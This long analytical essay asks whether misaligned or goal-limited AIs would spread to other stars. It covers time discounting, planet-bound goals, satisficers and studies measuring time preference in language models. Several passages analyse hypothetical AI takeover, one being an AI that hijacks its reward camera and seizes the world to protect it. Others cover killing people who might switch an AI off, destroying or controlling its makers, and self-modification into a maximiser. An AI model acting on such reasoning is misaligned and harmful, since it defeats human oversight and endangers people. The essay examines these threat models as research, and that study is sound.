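The best argument that impatient AIs would stay at home is that they might discount the future by the time they experience. An AI might halve the value of a benefit for every ten years of that time, much as an investor might, but think far faster than a person. If it thought more than about 45 times faster, the value would halve in under 81 calendar days, and the AI would not go even to the nearest star. PhilGoetz thought a thousandfold speed-up was a conservative guess, and at that speed the value would halve in less than four days.

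Shulman pointed out a way round this in the comments on *Rationalists don't care about the future*. An agent that discounts only the time it feels could put itself into storage while probes colonized space, and wake up when they had finished. It would feel no delay, so it wouldn't discount the result. Shulman said he wouldn't want this himself, since he doesn't care whether distant galaxies fill with happy people in five years or a billion, and he concluded that discounting described his concerns badly. An AI that really did discount by felt time would have a strong reason to store itself this way. The main drawback is that it would have to trust its probes and defences to work while it was switched off. It might instead keep a copy running very slowly to watch over them.

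### Whether impatience would last

Some apparent impatience is only a means to something else. PhilGoetz inferred a discount rate from investment returns, but Rayhawk objected that investors might prefer money now because they can make it grow. That preference lasts only as long as the growth does, and Paul Christiano noted in the same discussion that known physics doesn't allow exponential growth forever. An AI that was impatient for this reason would become patient just as its home system filled up and other stars became its best investment, so impatience would keep an AI at home only if it were part of the AI's final goal.

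It isn't clear why an AI would have a goal that discounts the future. In *Rationality and Future Discounting*, Ahmed (2018) writes that the best justification for discounting is roughly that less of you will be around to enjoy the more distant future. He argues that the standard version of this argument supports only a form of discounting that others can exploit. The argument seems even weaker for an AI that can copy itself exactly.

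In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson gives an evolutionary reason why people discount the future. A child carries only half of each parent's genes, so natural selection should lead parents to discount by about a factor of two per generation. He thinks this roughly matches actual rates of return. A commenter replied that ageing explains more of human discounting, because people have little reason to save for a future self who will be old. Neither reason applies to an AI that doesn't age and passes on its whole goal to its copies.

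Training could be another source of impatience. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, designers usually multiply rewards by a fixed factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward's value halves in 69 steps. If the AI adopted this factor as part of its final goal and each step lasted a day, it would be just impatient enough not to go to the nearest star. With a factor of 0.999, the value would halve in nearly two years, and the AI would go. Real steps are often much shorter than a day, which would make the AI more impatient. But it is uncertain whether training gives an AI any such goal.

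An AI that discounts the future exponentially has no reason to build a more patient successor, because the successor would save resources for dates that the AI considers nearly worthless. But it also has little reason to make sure that its distant descendants stay impatient. If the value it places on an outcome halves with every ten years of delay, it values an outcome a century away about a thousandth as much as the same outcome today.

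A hyperbolic discounter does have a reason to build patient successors. Shulman observed that people care much more about themselves than about future generations, but hardly distinguish between the hundredth generation and the hundred-and-first. If they could bind their descendants, they would choose a policy that favours the present generation and takes a long view after that. An AI able to rewrite itself could do this by fixing in advance how much weight it gives each future date. Its discount rate after *t* years would then be *k*/(1 + *kt*), which is always less than 1/*t*, where *k* is now measured per year. After a century the rate would be below 1 per cent a year, however impatient the AI had been at the start. Within 100,000 years it would be patient enough to send probes to Andromeda.

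Competition might push in the same direction. In *Long Views Are Coming*, Hanson argues that selection will eventually favour agents that care about the distant future and can plan for it, until they dominate. He admits that very little of this has happened yet. Almost all evolved behaviour is aimed at the short term, human organizations fail badly at plans longer than a few years, and machine learning systems mostly react to their immediate situation even when training rewards the final outcome. He suspects that cultures have been slow to find reliable ways to plan for the long term.

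This process needs rivals that differ in patience, which a single AI in control of its planet does not have. But its copies could come to differ over time, and different civilizations would produce different AIs. Those patient enough to launch would end up controlling the stars. An AI that planned only as far ahead as a farmer saving seed for next spring would already be close to the threshold in the second row of the table.

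### How patient present language models are

Researchers have begun to measure time preference in language models, mostly with questions about money. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used the Kirby questionnaire and found that people discounted three to eight times more steeply than the models. The human comparison group had a *k* of about 0.013 per day, so a reward lost half its value in about 77 days. For the models, this would take about 230 to 615 days. If these were exponential halving times, the human group would narrowly fail the test for the nearest star and the models would pass it, though only the more patient models would pass if building took another 31 years.

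These figures are probably weak evidence of what an AI would want for its own sake. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found the preference unstable across contexts. Step-by-step reasoning made a small model more impatient and a somewhat larger one more patient. They also tested 30 models on deadlines, with 960 questions that offered $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Their main model, the small Qwen3-4B, still chose the larger sum about half the time, mainly because of the order of the options. Only leading commercial models, including the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, got 95 to 100 per cent right, and the smaller Claude models did so using a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

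Other tests give similar results. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models chose between smaller, sooner sums and larger, later ones across a range of amounts and delays. A consistent discounter should become more willing to wait as the extra money grows and the delay shrinks. Most of the models, including several that reason before answering, did not show this pattern. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, measured how much a model's choices shift when the prompt encourages it to think about the future or the present. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt was future-oriented. Mazyaki and colleagues also report that models that reasoned correctly about time were future-oriented when deciding as AIs.

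A test of an AI's impatience may not measure the AI's own preferences. *EconEvals* (2025) has a model choose between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years, then calculates the yearly interest rate that best fits its answers. But the prompt tells the model that it is choosing for a user, so a patient answer may just be sound financial advice.

Researchers can also change these preferences directly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a fixed pattern to Qwen3-4B's internal activity while it ran, which multiplied the odds of it favouring a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. Adding the opposite pattern pushed it towards short-term answers. Time preference in these systems looks more like an adjustable tendency than a settled final goal, so it is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would prefer.

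### Why an impatient AI is still dangerous

PhilGoetz saw one advantage in AIs that don't care about the future. Such an AI might neglect space, but it wouldn't kill most of humanity to remove a threat to some distant goal. That holds for distant threats, but the AI could still have reason to kill people who might switch it off tomorrow, or to seize resources on Earth that are within reach today. It also has less reason to hold back for fear of later consequences.

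Suppose an AI values a reward half as much for each month it has to wait. A takeover that needs three months of preparation still keeps an eighth of its value, which is easily worth it if the AI gains control of the planet. The payoff from the nearest star is 102 months away, so its value shrinks to about two parts in 10³¹, and the AI doesn't go there. Such an AI could destroy its makers and leave the sky silent. This explains the silence only if nearly every misaligned AI is patient enough to take over but too impatient to launch a probe. In calendar time, the halving period would have to fall in a narrow range, from perhaps a few days to a few months, or up to a few years if building at the destination is slow. A fast AI that discounts by the time it experiences could fall in this range with ordinary human impatience, provided that it never thinks of switching itself off for the journey.

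## An AI whose goal concerns only its home planet or its makers

An AI can be endlessly patient and still see no use in other stars, because everything it wants may be in one place. The questioner in the 2014 LessWrong exchange thought such AIs the most likely to arise by accident. Four goals of this kind need separate treatment:

- The AI wants its home planet to be in some state, such as covered with forest or free of a certain enemy.
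- It wants to serve its makers, or to control them.
- It wants a reward signal, the number its makers use to tell it how well it is doing, to stay high, and it guards the equipment that delivers the number.
- It wants nature to stay untouched.

All but the last of these goals limit where outcomes matter, but not where the AI can get the means to achieve them. An AI might still go to other stars to get something it needs at home.

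### How much a single planet can use

The simplest argument for staying at home is that energy from other stars would arrive too late, but this matters mainly for short-term goals. A probe travelling at half the speed of light needs about 39.5 years to reach the nearest star and build the kind of collectors that Armstrong and Sandberg describe. Power sent home as laser light takes another 4.25 years, so the first of it arrives about 44 years after launch. That is too late for a weapon that needs only a week to do its job, but the delay hardly matters to an AI that wants a forest to stand for a thousand years.

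The usual reply is that a goal can be local and still have no upper limit. For example, an AI might want as much as possible of something on its own planet. But physics limits how much matter and energy it could use there. The Earth has to radiate away all the energy it takes in, and at present it intercepts one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. If an AI brought in 10,000 times as much, the temperature would rise about tenfold, to roughly 2,500 kelvin, which is hot enough to melt rock. That would take less than a hundred-thousandth of the Sun's output, so the planet would overheat long before the AI had used all the Sun's power.

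Gravity similarly limits how much matter can fit in a given space. A cold ball of iron the size of the Earth could weigh about as much as the Sun, but one much heavier would collapse. An AI that wanted to pack as much iron as possible into the space the Earth now occupies would therefore need roughly the amount of matter already available in the Sun.

Distant resources can still help with thinking, which an AI can do anywhere. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky speculated that an AI trying to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build computers. An AI that wanted the best possible poem carved on a rock at home could likewise use a galaxy of computers to search for the poem, then send the text home by radio. So an AI that wants as much as possible of something at home has little reason to expand if the goal is a quantity of material,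 but a strong reason if the goal takes unlimited searching.

### An agent that cares about only some regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent that cares about some parts of the universe and not others. The model's universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action for each. The resources it assigns to a region determine what it can do there, and an action can change the region's state, use up resources or produce new ones. The agent scores the final state of each region and always follows a plan with the highest possible total score. The model can represent space travel by including regions where the agent can do nothing until it has obtained and spent certain resources.

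An AI is indifferent to a region if it gives every state of that region the same score, so an AI with a planetary goal is indifferent to every region except its home. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that, under two conditions, every best plan for such an AI takes resources from a region it is indifferent to. First, there must be a way of acting in that region that gives back everything it uses and produces something extra. They call this a "cheap lunch", and their example is a solar panel, which takes energy to make but later generates more than that. Second, the extra resources must let the AI do better in the regions it cares about than it could without them.

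They extended the result to regions that the agent cares about a little. Let *u* be the best total it can reach elsewhere without a region's resources, *U* the total it can reach elsewhere with them, and Δ the difference between the best and worst scores for the region itself. Every best plan takes resources from the region if

*U* > *u* + Δ

A mild preference for leaving a distant star alone will therefore not protect the star if its resources are useful enough at home.

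The theorem assumes, rather than proves, that distant resources are useful at home. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's illustrative example, this assumption soon fails for an AI that cares only about its home. Each region is a row of entries that are 0, 1 or burnt. The agent can burn an entry to get a unit of energy, or spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, with some rows counting for more than others. They showed that it burns nearly every entry in a row that counts for nothing, provided that there are enough 0s elsewhere. But suppose only the home row counts and each row has 1,000 entries. The agent then needs at most 1,000 units of energy, which it can get from one other row. Burning the rest of the universe wouldn't change its score, so some of its best plans do that and others leave the rest alone.

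The model also omits travel time, the basis of the simplest argument for staying at home, because resources from any region go into a common pool that the agent can use anywhere at the next step. It omits the best reasons for leaving too. The agent has no need to insure against surprises, since it knows exactly what each action will do, and it has nothing to defend afterwards because only the final state counts. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that real regions are not independent, that no real agent can find the best plan every time, and that their agent is not part of the world it acts on.

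In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) objects that results from such a model depend on detailed assumptions about the environment, so they give only limited support to claims about a wide range of goals and situations. The model is also one of the two main targets of Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*. In the LessWrong discussion *I was surprised that the instrumental convergence hypothesis had been proven*, a commenter asked how sensitive the result was to changes in the toy model, but expected instrumental convergence to hold in many other models. For an AI that cares only about its home, the result is quite sensitive to such changes because it depends on how many resources the home can use.

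### An AI that guards its reward

An AI trained with rewards may come to want the reward itself. Dewey was among the first to warn, in *Learning What to Value* (2011), that such an AI might hijack its own reward. *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, examines what the AI might do next. Cohen explained the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

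He imagines a magic box that displays a number between zero and one, showing how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the AI as its reward. The AI's past rewards could depend on either the number on the box or the number the camera sees, since the two have always matched. To find out which is right, the AI could put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward would match the paper, so it would conclude that its reward depends on what the camera sees. The surest way to keep the number the camera sees high is to take over the world and use all available resources to stop anyone from interfering.

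The argument rests on five assumptions:

1. A very advanced AI forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and understands the value of finding things out.
3. It does not start out thinking the camera explanation far less plausible than the box explanation.
4. It can test the two explanations cheaply.
5. Taking over is possible.

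Cohen thinks the third assumption fails for an AI that only plays chess, because the rules of chess are a much simpler explanation of its rewards than a computer on Earth is. He has also designed an agent for which the second assumption fails, though he expects ordinary progress to produce agents that meet it.

One interviewer suggested that the AI could just seal its room and hold up pieces of paper. Cohen asked what it would do if a comet came. The AI will use more resources if that cuts the chance of losing its reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million. Using energy doesn't lower its reward, so *C* is zero in the gain-versus-cost test.

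Guarding against comets doesn't require leaving the solar system, and an AI that discounted its rewards as steeply as many training methods do would not plan a million years ahead. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* suggests in a footnote that a reward-hijacking agent may never become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware. That may be true of some designs, but Cohen's AI has learned that its reward passes through a camera and a computer, so it has a reason to guard them. An AI that never learned this would be unlikely to take over the world for its reward.

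### Goals achieved once and goals maintained

The If Anyone Builds It page *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* extends the argument about interference to aliens. An AI that wants to defend one thing until the end of time would prefer to spend the universe's resources on defences, in case distant aliens arrive millions of years from now. In the page's example, an AI that wants only to paint a particular car red might spend extra energy making sure the car is red, and build defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue.

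Only the defences concern the future, and whether the AI wants them depends on whether its goal can be completed. If the goal is that the car should be red at some point, the AI achieves it once and nobody can undo it. The AI might still check its work, but it has nothing to guard. If the goal is that the car should stay red, the work never ends. The goal of a weapon meant to destroy an enemy is ambiguous in the same way, because the weapon can finish killing every soldier in an army but can never finish making sure that no such army exists again.

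Maintenance goals can also differ in how long they last. An AI might care about keeping the car red only until a fixed date, or it might value every year the car stays red equally, without end. A threat a billion years away is worth as much attention as one next week only if the AI values every year equally.

### Defence against distant arrivals

Guarding something forever might seem to require a galaxy, but that depends on what kind of protection a galaxy gives. One kind is warning. Suppose an AI places watch posts *d* light-years from home. When an intruder passes one at a share *v* of the speed of light, the post sends a signal home. The signal takes *d* years and the intruder takes *d*/*v* years, so the warning in years is

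*d* × (1/*v* − 1)

The table gives the warning for several distances, using the star density near the Sun.

| Position of the watch posts | Star systems inside | Warning at 50% of light speed | At 80% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest star, 4.25 light-years | 1 | 4.25 years | 13 months | 16 days |
| 20 light-years | about 130 | 20 years | 5 years | 74 days |
| 100 light-years | about 17,000 | 100 years | 25 years | 1 year |
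| Above and below the galaxy's disc, about 1,000 light-years | millions | 1,000 years | 250 years | 10 years |
| Nearest rim of the galaxy, about 24,000 light-years | hundreds of billions | 24,000 years | 6,000 years | 240 years |

A single outpost covers only one direction, so an intruder from the other side of the sky would not pass it. Even outposts throughout a galaxy would give much less warning than the galaxy's size suggests, because its disc is thin and an intruder could come from above or below.

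The AI also needs time to act on the warning. If it had to start by turning Mercury into a swarm of solar collectors, it would need 31 years' notice. That would require posts 31 light-years away for an intruder travelling at half the speed of light, and about 3,100 light-years away for one travelling at 99 per cent. It would be easier to build the swarm in advance, after which a few weeks' notice might be enough. Posts are also unnecessary against any civilization whose expansion changes stars, since telescopes at home would show the changes at least as early.

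The energy needed for the outposts would not stop the AI, but the risk they create is a more serious problem. Launching a 1,000-tonne probe to each of 17,000 stars would use less than a second of the Sun's output, and launching one to every star in the galaxy would use about three and a half months of it. Suppose, for illustration, that each outpost able to think and copy itself has a one-in-a-billion chance of changing its goals and coming back as an enemy. The chance that at least one does so is about one in eight million with 130 outposts and about one in 60,000 with 17,000. With 250 billion outposts, the AI should expect about 250 enemies.

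The AI has to compare this risk with the chance that someone else arrives. Nobody has taken the Earth in 4.5 billion years, but this is only weak evidence that arrivals are rare, because people could evolve only on a planet that nobody had taken. If arrivals happened on average once every 4.5 billion years, the chance of at least one in the next five billion would be about two in three. A ring of 17,000 outposts that lowered this chance by a tenth of a percentage point would remove sixty times as much danger as it added, but outposts throughout the galaxy would add more danger than they removed.

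If Anyone Builds It's argument is harder to answer when the enemy has far greater resources, because warning is then little use. An AI with one star could not hold off an AI with a billion, so it might want as much matter as possible before they met. It might also manage with less, if it could make capturing its system use up more resources than the attacker would gain. An expanding paperclip maximiser would gain almost nothing from one more star, and should leave it alone if the fight would use up more than a star's worth of resources. This defence works only if attacking takes a lot of resources, and it may not. The 1,000-tonne probe, used as a missile, would hit with the energy of about three million megatons of TNT, yet launching it would use almost none of the attacker's resources.

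How far a guarding AI expands therefore depends mainly on how much it trusts its copies. If it were certain they would stay loyal, it would have good reason to gather all the resources it could, and it would be as visible as a paperclip maximiser. If it weren't, it would probably stop at a modest number of outposts or use simple sensors that can't copy themselves, and distant astronomers would not notice either.

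### When the Sun runs out

Even if nobody else ever comes, the Sun threatens anything that has to last. It is slowly getting brighter and will probably make the Earth too hot for most life within one or two billion years. In about five billion years it will swell into a red giant. An AI that wants a forest to stand forever must therefore move the forest or change its surroundings.

It could do the second without leaving home. It could shade the planet or remove some of the Sun's mass, since lighter stars burn more slowly. It could also take the Sun apart, store the hydrogen and fuse it when needed, in which case distant observers would see a single star go dark. Fusing all the Sun's hydrogen would release about 9 × 10⁴⁴ joules, while the Earth receives about 5.4 × 10²⁴ joules of sunlight a year. If no energy were wasted, the hydrogen could light the Earth at its present strength for about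 1.6 × 10²⁰ years, some 30 billion times longer than the Sun has left.

The AI would need other stars much sooner if it wanted the Sun to keep shining as it does now. Even if it kept mixing the Sun so that all the hydrogen could burn, the fuel would last only about 70 billion years, and then it would have to bring in more. It would have no reason to start now, because small, dim stars keep most of their hydrogen for far longer than that and the rest of the galaxy is not moving out of reach.

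An AI that cares only about its home planet but counts every year equally should want every star it can get, as a paperclip maximiser would, because each additional star lights the planet for another 10²⁰ years. That includes stars in other galaxies, which it would have to reach before they recede out of range. An AI that regarded a trillion years as nearly as good as forever would not have this reason to expand.

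### An AI tied to its makers

Whether an AI that serves its makers expands into space depends first on what they want. If they settle other stars, it has to go with them, since even settlers at the nearest star would wait 8.5 years for an answer to a question sent home. An AI that wants as many contented makers as possible has an open-ended goal, so it would fill the galaxy with them whether or not they had planned to go.

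An AI that wants to control its makers has a reason to keep them on their home planet. It could control a colony only through a copy of itself, and it may doubt that the copy would stay loyal, so stopping the ships would be easier. This would explain why we see no sign of other civilizations without anyone dying, provided that the AI also kept dissenters from leaving and that the same thing happened to almost every civilization.

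It is less obvious what such an AI would do once its makers were dead. If it wanted to fulfil as many of their wishes as possible, it would have a reason to keep them alive, or to recreate them if they died by accident, so it would not deliberately kill them all. But if it wanted as few unfulfilled wishes as possible, killing them all would achieve this completely, because the dead have no wishes. It would then only have to make sure that nobody brought them back.

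Minimising unfulfilled wishes is a local task only if the goal covers only the makers' wishes. If it covers those of any thinking being, the AI has a reason to visit every planet where such beings might evolve, and it could do this without altering any stars. An AI might also keep carrying out its makers' instructions after they had died. If those instructions included settling the galaxy, the probes would keep going, and the makers' extinction would make no difference to what astronomers saw.

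### An AI that wants nature left alone

The clearest case of a goal that forbids expansion is a wish to leave nature untouched, which makes *G* negative in the gain-versus-cost test. An AI that valued using as few resources as possible would also stay at home, but its reason would be that it rated *C* as high.

An AI that only wants to avoid disturbing nature has no reason to leave its planet. But if it wants nature to stay undisturbed by anyone, it has a reason to stop others, which may mean keeping a small probe in every star system where a civilization could arise. An AI that killed its makers to save its planet's forests has already shown that it is willing to act against others, and unless it cares only about its own planet, it should care about what happens elsewhere.

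An AI that expanded to preserve nature would do so quietly, since it would want every star to look as it did before. A galaxy full of its probes would look empty from a distance. But this explanation for why we see no aliens is hard to reconcile with human history. People have cleared forests for thousands of years and burned coal on an industrial scale for more than two centuries, and nothing has stopped them. Either no such AI has reached the solar system, or it counts the damage a native species does to its own planet as part of nature.

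## An AI whose goal can be fully met

A goal can be limited in amount as well as in place. An AI that wants only nine paperclips seems to have no use for a second planet, but many writers on AI risk expect it to expand anyway. They and the sceptics disagree partly about what it means for an AI to have enough, and partly about whether it would act on gains so small that any person would ignore them.

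### Four designs that might settle for enough

To compare the designs, let *N* be the number of paperclips an AI ends up with, and let E[*N*] be the average number it expects, weighting each possible outcome by its probability.

- An AI with a ceiling on value counts paperclips up to nine and ignores the rest. It tries to make E[min(*N*, 9)] as large as possible, where min picks the smaller of two numbers.
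- An AI with diminishing returns but no ceiling values each paperclip less than the one before, though always a little. Its value might grow with the logarithm of *N*.
- A satisficer accepts any option it expects to be good enough. With a target of nine, it is content with any option for which E[*N*] is at least nine.
- An AI that dislikes effort has a ceiling on value and also subtracts something for the work it does.

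The satisficer and the AI with a ceiling are easy to confuse. The AI with a ceiling caps the count and then averages, whereas the satisficer averages first and then caps the result, which gives min(E[*N*], 9). *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Stuart Armstrong, 2011) describes a satisficer that stops once it is 90 per cent sure that it has built ten paperclips, because its average is then nine. An AI with a ceiling of nine would value the same situation at only 8.1, so it would carry on.

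A commenter on the post illustrated the difference with a gamble that has a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips and otherwise produces none, for an average of ten. The table compares this gamble with getting nine paperclips for certain.

| Design | Value of nine for certain | Value of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 9 | 10 | The gamble |
| Ceiling of nine | 9 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | The certain nine |
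| Logarithmic value, ln(1 + *N*) | 2.3 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁹⁸ | The certain nine |
| Satisficer with a target of nine | Good enough | Good enough | Either |
| Ceiling of nine, minus effort | 9, less the work | Almost nothing, less the work | The certain nine, unless they take too much work |

An AI's goal can have a ceiling too high to reach within the solar system. An AI that wanted 10⁴⁰ one-gram paperclips, for example, would need as much matter as five million Suns contain, so it would have to expand to finish. A goal can also have a ceiling that the AI never reaches. Another commenter suggested valuing *N* paperclips at *N*/(*N* + 1), which gets ever closer to 1 without reaching it. If the AI turned the whole mass of the Sun into one-gram paperclips, the value would be about 5 × 10⁻³⁴ short of 1, so the AI could gain no more than that from the rest of the universe.

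### Why diminishing returns are not enough

Diminishing returns give an AI little reason not to expand if the value it can gain has no ceiling. Suppose that value grows with the logarithm of the energy the AI controls. If it has *n* stars, one more adds roughly 1/*n*. The 1,000-tonne probe that could claim that star uses about one part in 10¹² of a single star's yearly output, so sending it lowers the AI's value by less than 10⁻¹²/*n*. Both numbers shrink as the AI grows, but the gain stays at least a trillion times larger than the loss. An AI that always prefers more to less will take a sure gain, however small.

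Diminishing returns make the AI more careful with gambles. Suppose it values each doubling of its resources equally, starting from one kilogram. The Sun's mass is then worth about 101 doublings, and the 4 × 10²⁰ stars that probes from Earth could reach add about 68 more. An AI that already had the Sun's mass would accept a risk of up to 40 per cent of losing all but one kilogram for the chance to gain all those stars. A paperclip maximiser would accept near-certain ruin, but 40 per cent is still far more risk than launching probes is likely to involve.

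Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, reaches the opposite conclusion. He defines diminishing returns as growth that is eventually slower than every root of the resources used, so a logarithm qualifies but a square root, or even a hundredth root, does not. He chose this definition because squaring such a slowly growing benefit, or raising it to any other fixed power, leaves it just as insignificant. He cites findings that people's well-being rises with the logarithm of their income, and that rich countries are often past the point where more resources add much to it. From this he infers that old civilizations and superintelligent AIs may have no incentive to colonize whole galaxies. He doesn't think colonization would be difficult, since he estimates that probes starting near the centre of the Milky Way at a tenth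 of the speed of light could settle all of it in about 500,000 years.

The inference holds only if expansion has some downside that does not shrink as the AI gets richer. Vallstrom argues that there is one, because evolution favours cooperation, especially among the wealthy, so advanced societies and AIs would want a good reason before doing anything with so large an impact. Suppose an AI with logarithmic value counts each star it dismantles as a harm of 10⁻⁹. The billionth star adds 10⁻⁹, so the AI stops there, with less than half a per cent of the galaxy. If it counts the harm as 10⁻⁶, it stops at a million. This could explain why we see no galaxies that have been completely taken over, but the AI must have some concern for what it disturbs. An AI that has killed its makers is unlikely to have that concern, and if it has no rivals, the evolutionary pressure to cooperate no longer applies.

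He also allows for exceptions, such as superintelligent AIs that try to delay the end of usable energy in the universe, perhaps by interfering with the formation of stars or black holes. He suggests that astronomers might do better to look for such projects than for civilizations that use the energy of a whole galaxy.

### The satisficer on a game show

A satisficer appears to avoid these problems, since it neither tries to get more paperclips nor spends forever counting the ones it has. Armstrong argued that this wouldn't last if the AI could rewrite itself. A maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected value and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so a maximiser's expected number of paperclips is at least as high, unless others punish an agent for being a maximiser. A satisficer with a complicated plan might therefore find it easier to turn itself into a maximiser and let that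 carry out the plan.

His critics replied that a satisficer with a good enough plan already has no reason to change. A commenter called BruceyB answered with an example. Sally is a satisficer who wants an expected nine paperclips, and she goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses them she gets ten instead. As a satisficer she would take the nine, because nine is good enough, so before the toss she expects

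½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

which misses her target. A maximiser would refuse the nine and take the ten, for an expected

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

which meets it. Sally therefore has to rewrite herself as a maximiser before the toss.

The example works only because her target is higher than the 8.5 she expects as a satisficer but no higher than 9, the best result that anyone could achieve. She wouldn't need to rewrite herself to meet a lower target, and rewriting herself wouldn't help her meet a higher one. She also doesn't need to become a maximiser permanently, because a promise to refuse the first prize would be enough. As other commenters pointed out, an agent that chooses its whole strategy in advance would refuse it without rewriting anything. Armstrong concluded that such a satisficer already behaves like a maximiser, but this is true only when the target is that demanding. An AI that can defeat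 its makers would easily meet a target of nine paperclips, whether or not it changed itself.

Another critic thought Armstrong had modelled satisficers badly, because an agent's satisfaction ought to be part of its values. If an agent values nine paperclips as much as a million, it gains nothing by becoming a maximiser. Armstrong replied that this agent is already a maximiser, with a limit on what it values, and the two agreed that their disagreement was about terminology. But the difference matters for expansion into space. Once Sally becomes a maximiser without a cap, she wants as many paperclips as possible and would fill the universe with them, while a maximiser with capped values would expand only if reaching distant stars made it more certain of having nine.

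A satisficer's weakness is that its goal does little to restrict how it meets the target. Several commenters asked what it does when two plans are both good enough, and Armstrong could answer only that it needs some rule for breaking ties. If the target is nine paperclips, the AI could make them directly, or it could build a machine that copies itself and turns everything it finds into paperclips. One commenter thought the typical danger was a machine of this kind, which gathers resources to satisfy the AI that built it and then carries on unsupervised. The AI might be satisfied and stay where it is while the machine dismantled the galaxy. This seems unlikely when the target is easy, because making nine paperclips directly takes less work than designing the machine, but it becomes more likely as the target gets harder.

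Another commenter suggested that a satisficer might not try to take over the world, because doing so provokes opposition and modest requests are more likely to succeed. Such an AI might never destroy its makers, who would then decide whether anyone expanded into space.

### Agents that aim for a range

Armstrong later described an agent that does not turn into a maximiser in *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017). This "doubly bounded satisficer" aims to keep its expected value between a lower and an upper limit. An ordinary satisficer can become a maximiser because maximising always meets its target, but a doubly bounded satisficer can't, because maximising may exceed its upper limit.

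Such an agent behaves oddly. In his companion post, *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), an agent wants an average between 4 and 6 from three possible actions worth 0, 5 and 10, one of which is removed at random before it chooses. It can average 5 by taking 5 over 0, 10 over 5, and 0 over 10. Every consistent ranking of the three gives an average outside the range, so this agent needs the kind of circular preference that Omohundro thought advanced AIs would get rid of. Such an agent can also have reasons to stay ignorant. If it wants its confidence in something to stay between 40 and 60 per cent, it should not watch a video that would settle the matter.

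One commenter there thought the agent might still gather resources endlessly, to raise its 99.9 per cent chance of staying within the range to 99.999 per cent. Armstrong replied that the design allows this but doesn't require it. If the agent wants an average between 0.8 and 1, a plan with a 90 per cent chance of success is certain to give it 0.9. A tiny chance that its sensors or reasoning are wrong might lower this to 0.89, which is still in range. An agent that cares only about an average therefore doesn't need to keep raising its chance of success. But the upper limit applies only to paperclips, so the agent could still seize a galaxy for some other reason if it made only a few paperclips. Armstrong conceded that the design "isn't really any better" than a satisficer in this respect, because it can combine an extreme plan with deliberate inefficiency.

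*Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* introduces the SatisfIA project, which studies agents whose goal, in the simplest case, is to make the average of some quantity equal a chosen target.

### The universe for the sake of one sandwich

An AI whose goal can be fully met has a different reason to expand, which is to be more certain that the goal is met. In a 2014 discussion on LessWrong, one participant said he had wanted a sandwich that evening, and that going to a sandwich shop was a better way to get one than harnessing the Sun or expanding into other solar systems. He thought a very intelligent AI with the same goal would go to the shop too. Another participant replied that an AI has to be absolutely certain that the sandwich is genuine, that nobody will steal it, and that it can make another if this one goes bad, and that it needs the universe to be that certain. The extra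 certainty would be worth only a tiny amount, but the AI gives up nothing to get it.

Bostrom had made the same point in *Superintelligence*, where an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips can never rule out that it has "merely hallucinated" them. Continuing to work might therefore always have a higher expected value than stopping. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary for an online reading group, applies this to an AI that wants only ten paperclips. *Paperclips broad and narrow scope goals* calls this the over-verification problem and adds that people avoid it because they have other things to do.

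Checking is useful only if the result can change what the AI does next. If a count finds nine paperclips where there should be ten, the AI can make another. A deadline removes this benefit, so when the participant in the sandwich discussion changed the goal to getting a sandwich quickly, the other side agreed that it was safer. They still imagined that an AI left running after the deadline might take over the universe to study physics, hoping to travel back in time and deliver the sandwich.

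*Paperclips broad and narrow scope goals* makes a similar distinction. "Deliver milk in the next ten minutes" is fairly safe, because once the time is up, the AI can do nothing more to achieve the goal. "Deliver milk as soon as possible" is less safe, because an AI that has delivered the milk could still convert the Earth into computers to check that it had.

### What extra certainty is worth

Suppose an AI wants one sandwich to go on existing, and values this at 1 and anything else at 0. It has a way of checking the sandwich that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and the errors of separate checks are independent. Vallstrom gives the formula for duplicated efforts of this kind. If each succeeds with probability *p*, then at least one of *n* succeeds with probability

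1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.99 and ten checks, the remaining doubt is 0.01 multiplied by itself ten times, or 10⁻²⁰. (Vallstrom calls these returns logarithmic, but they flatten out much faster, since a logarithm keeps growing and a probability can't exceed 1.)

All the checks share some sources of doubt. The AI may have misunderstood what counts as a sandwich, or the mind that designed every check may be flawed. If the chance of such an error is 10⁻⁶, adding more checks of the same kind, even a galaxy full of them, would not reduce it. More careful thought might reduce it, and so might making one of every kind of sandwich, but neither requires the resources of another star.

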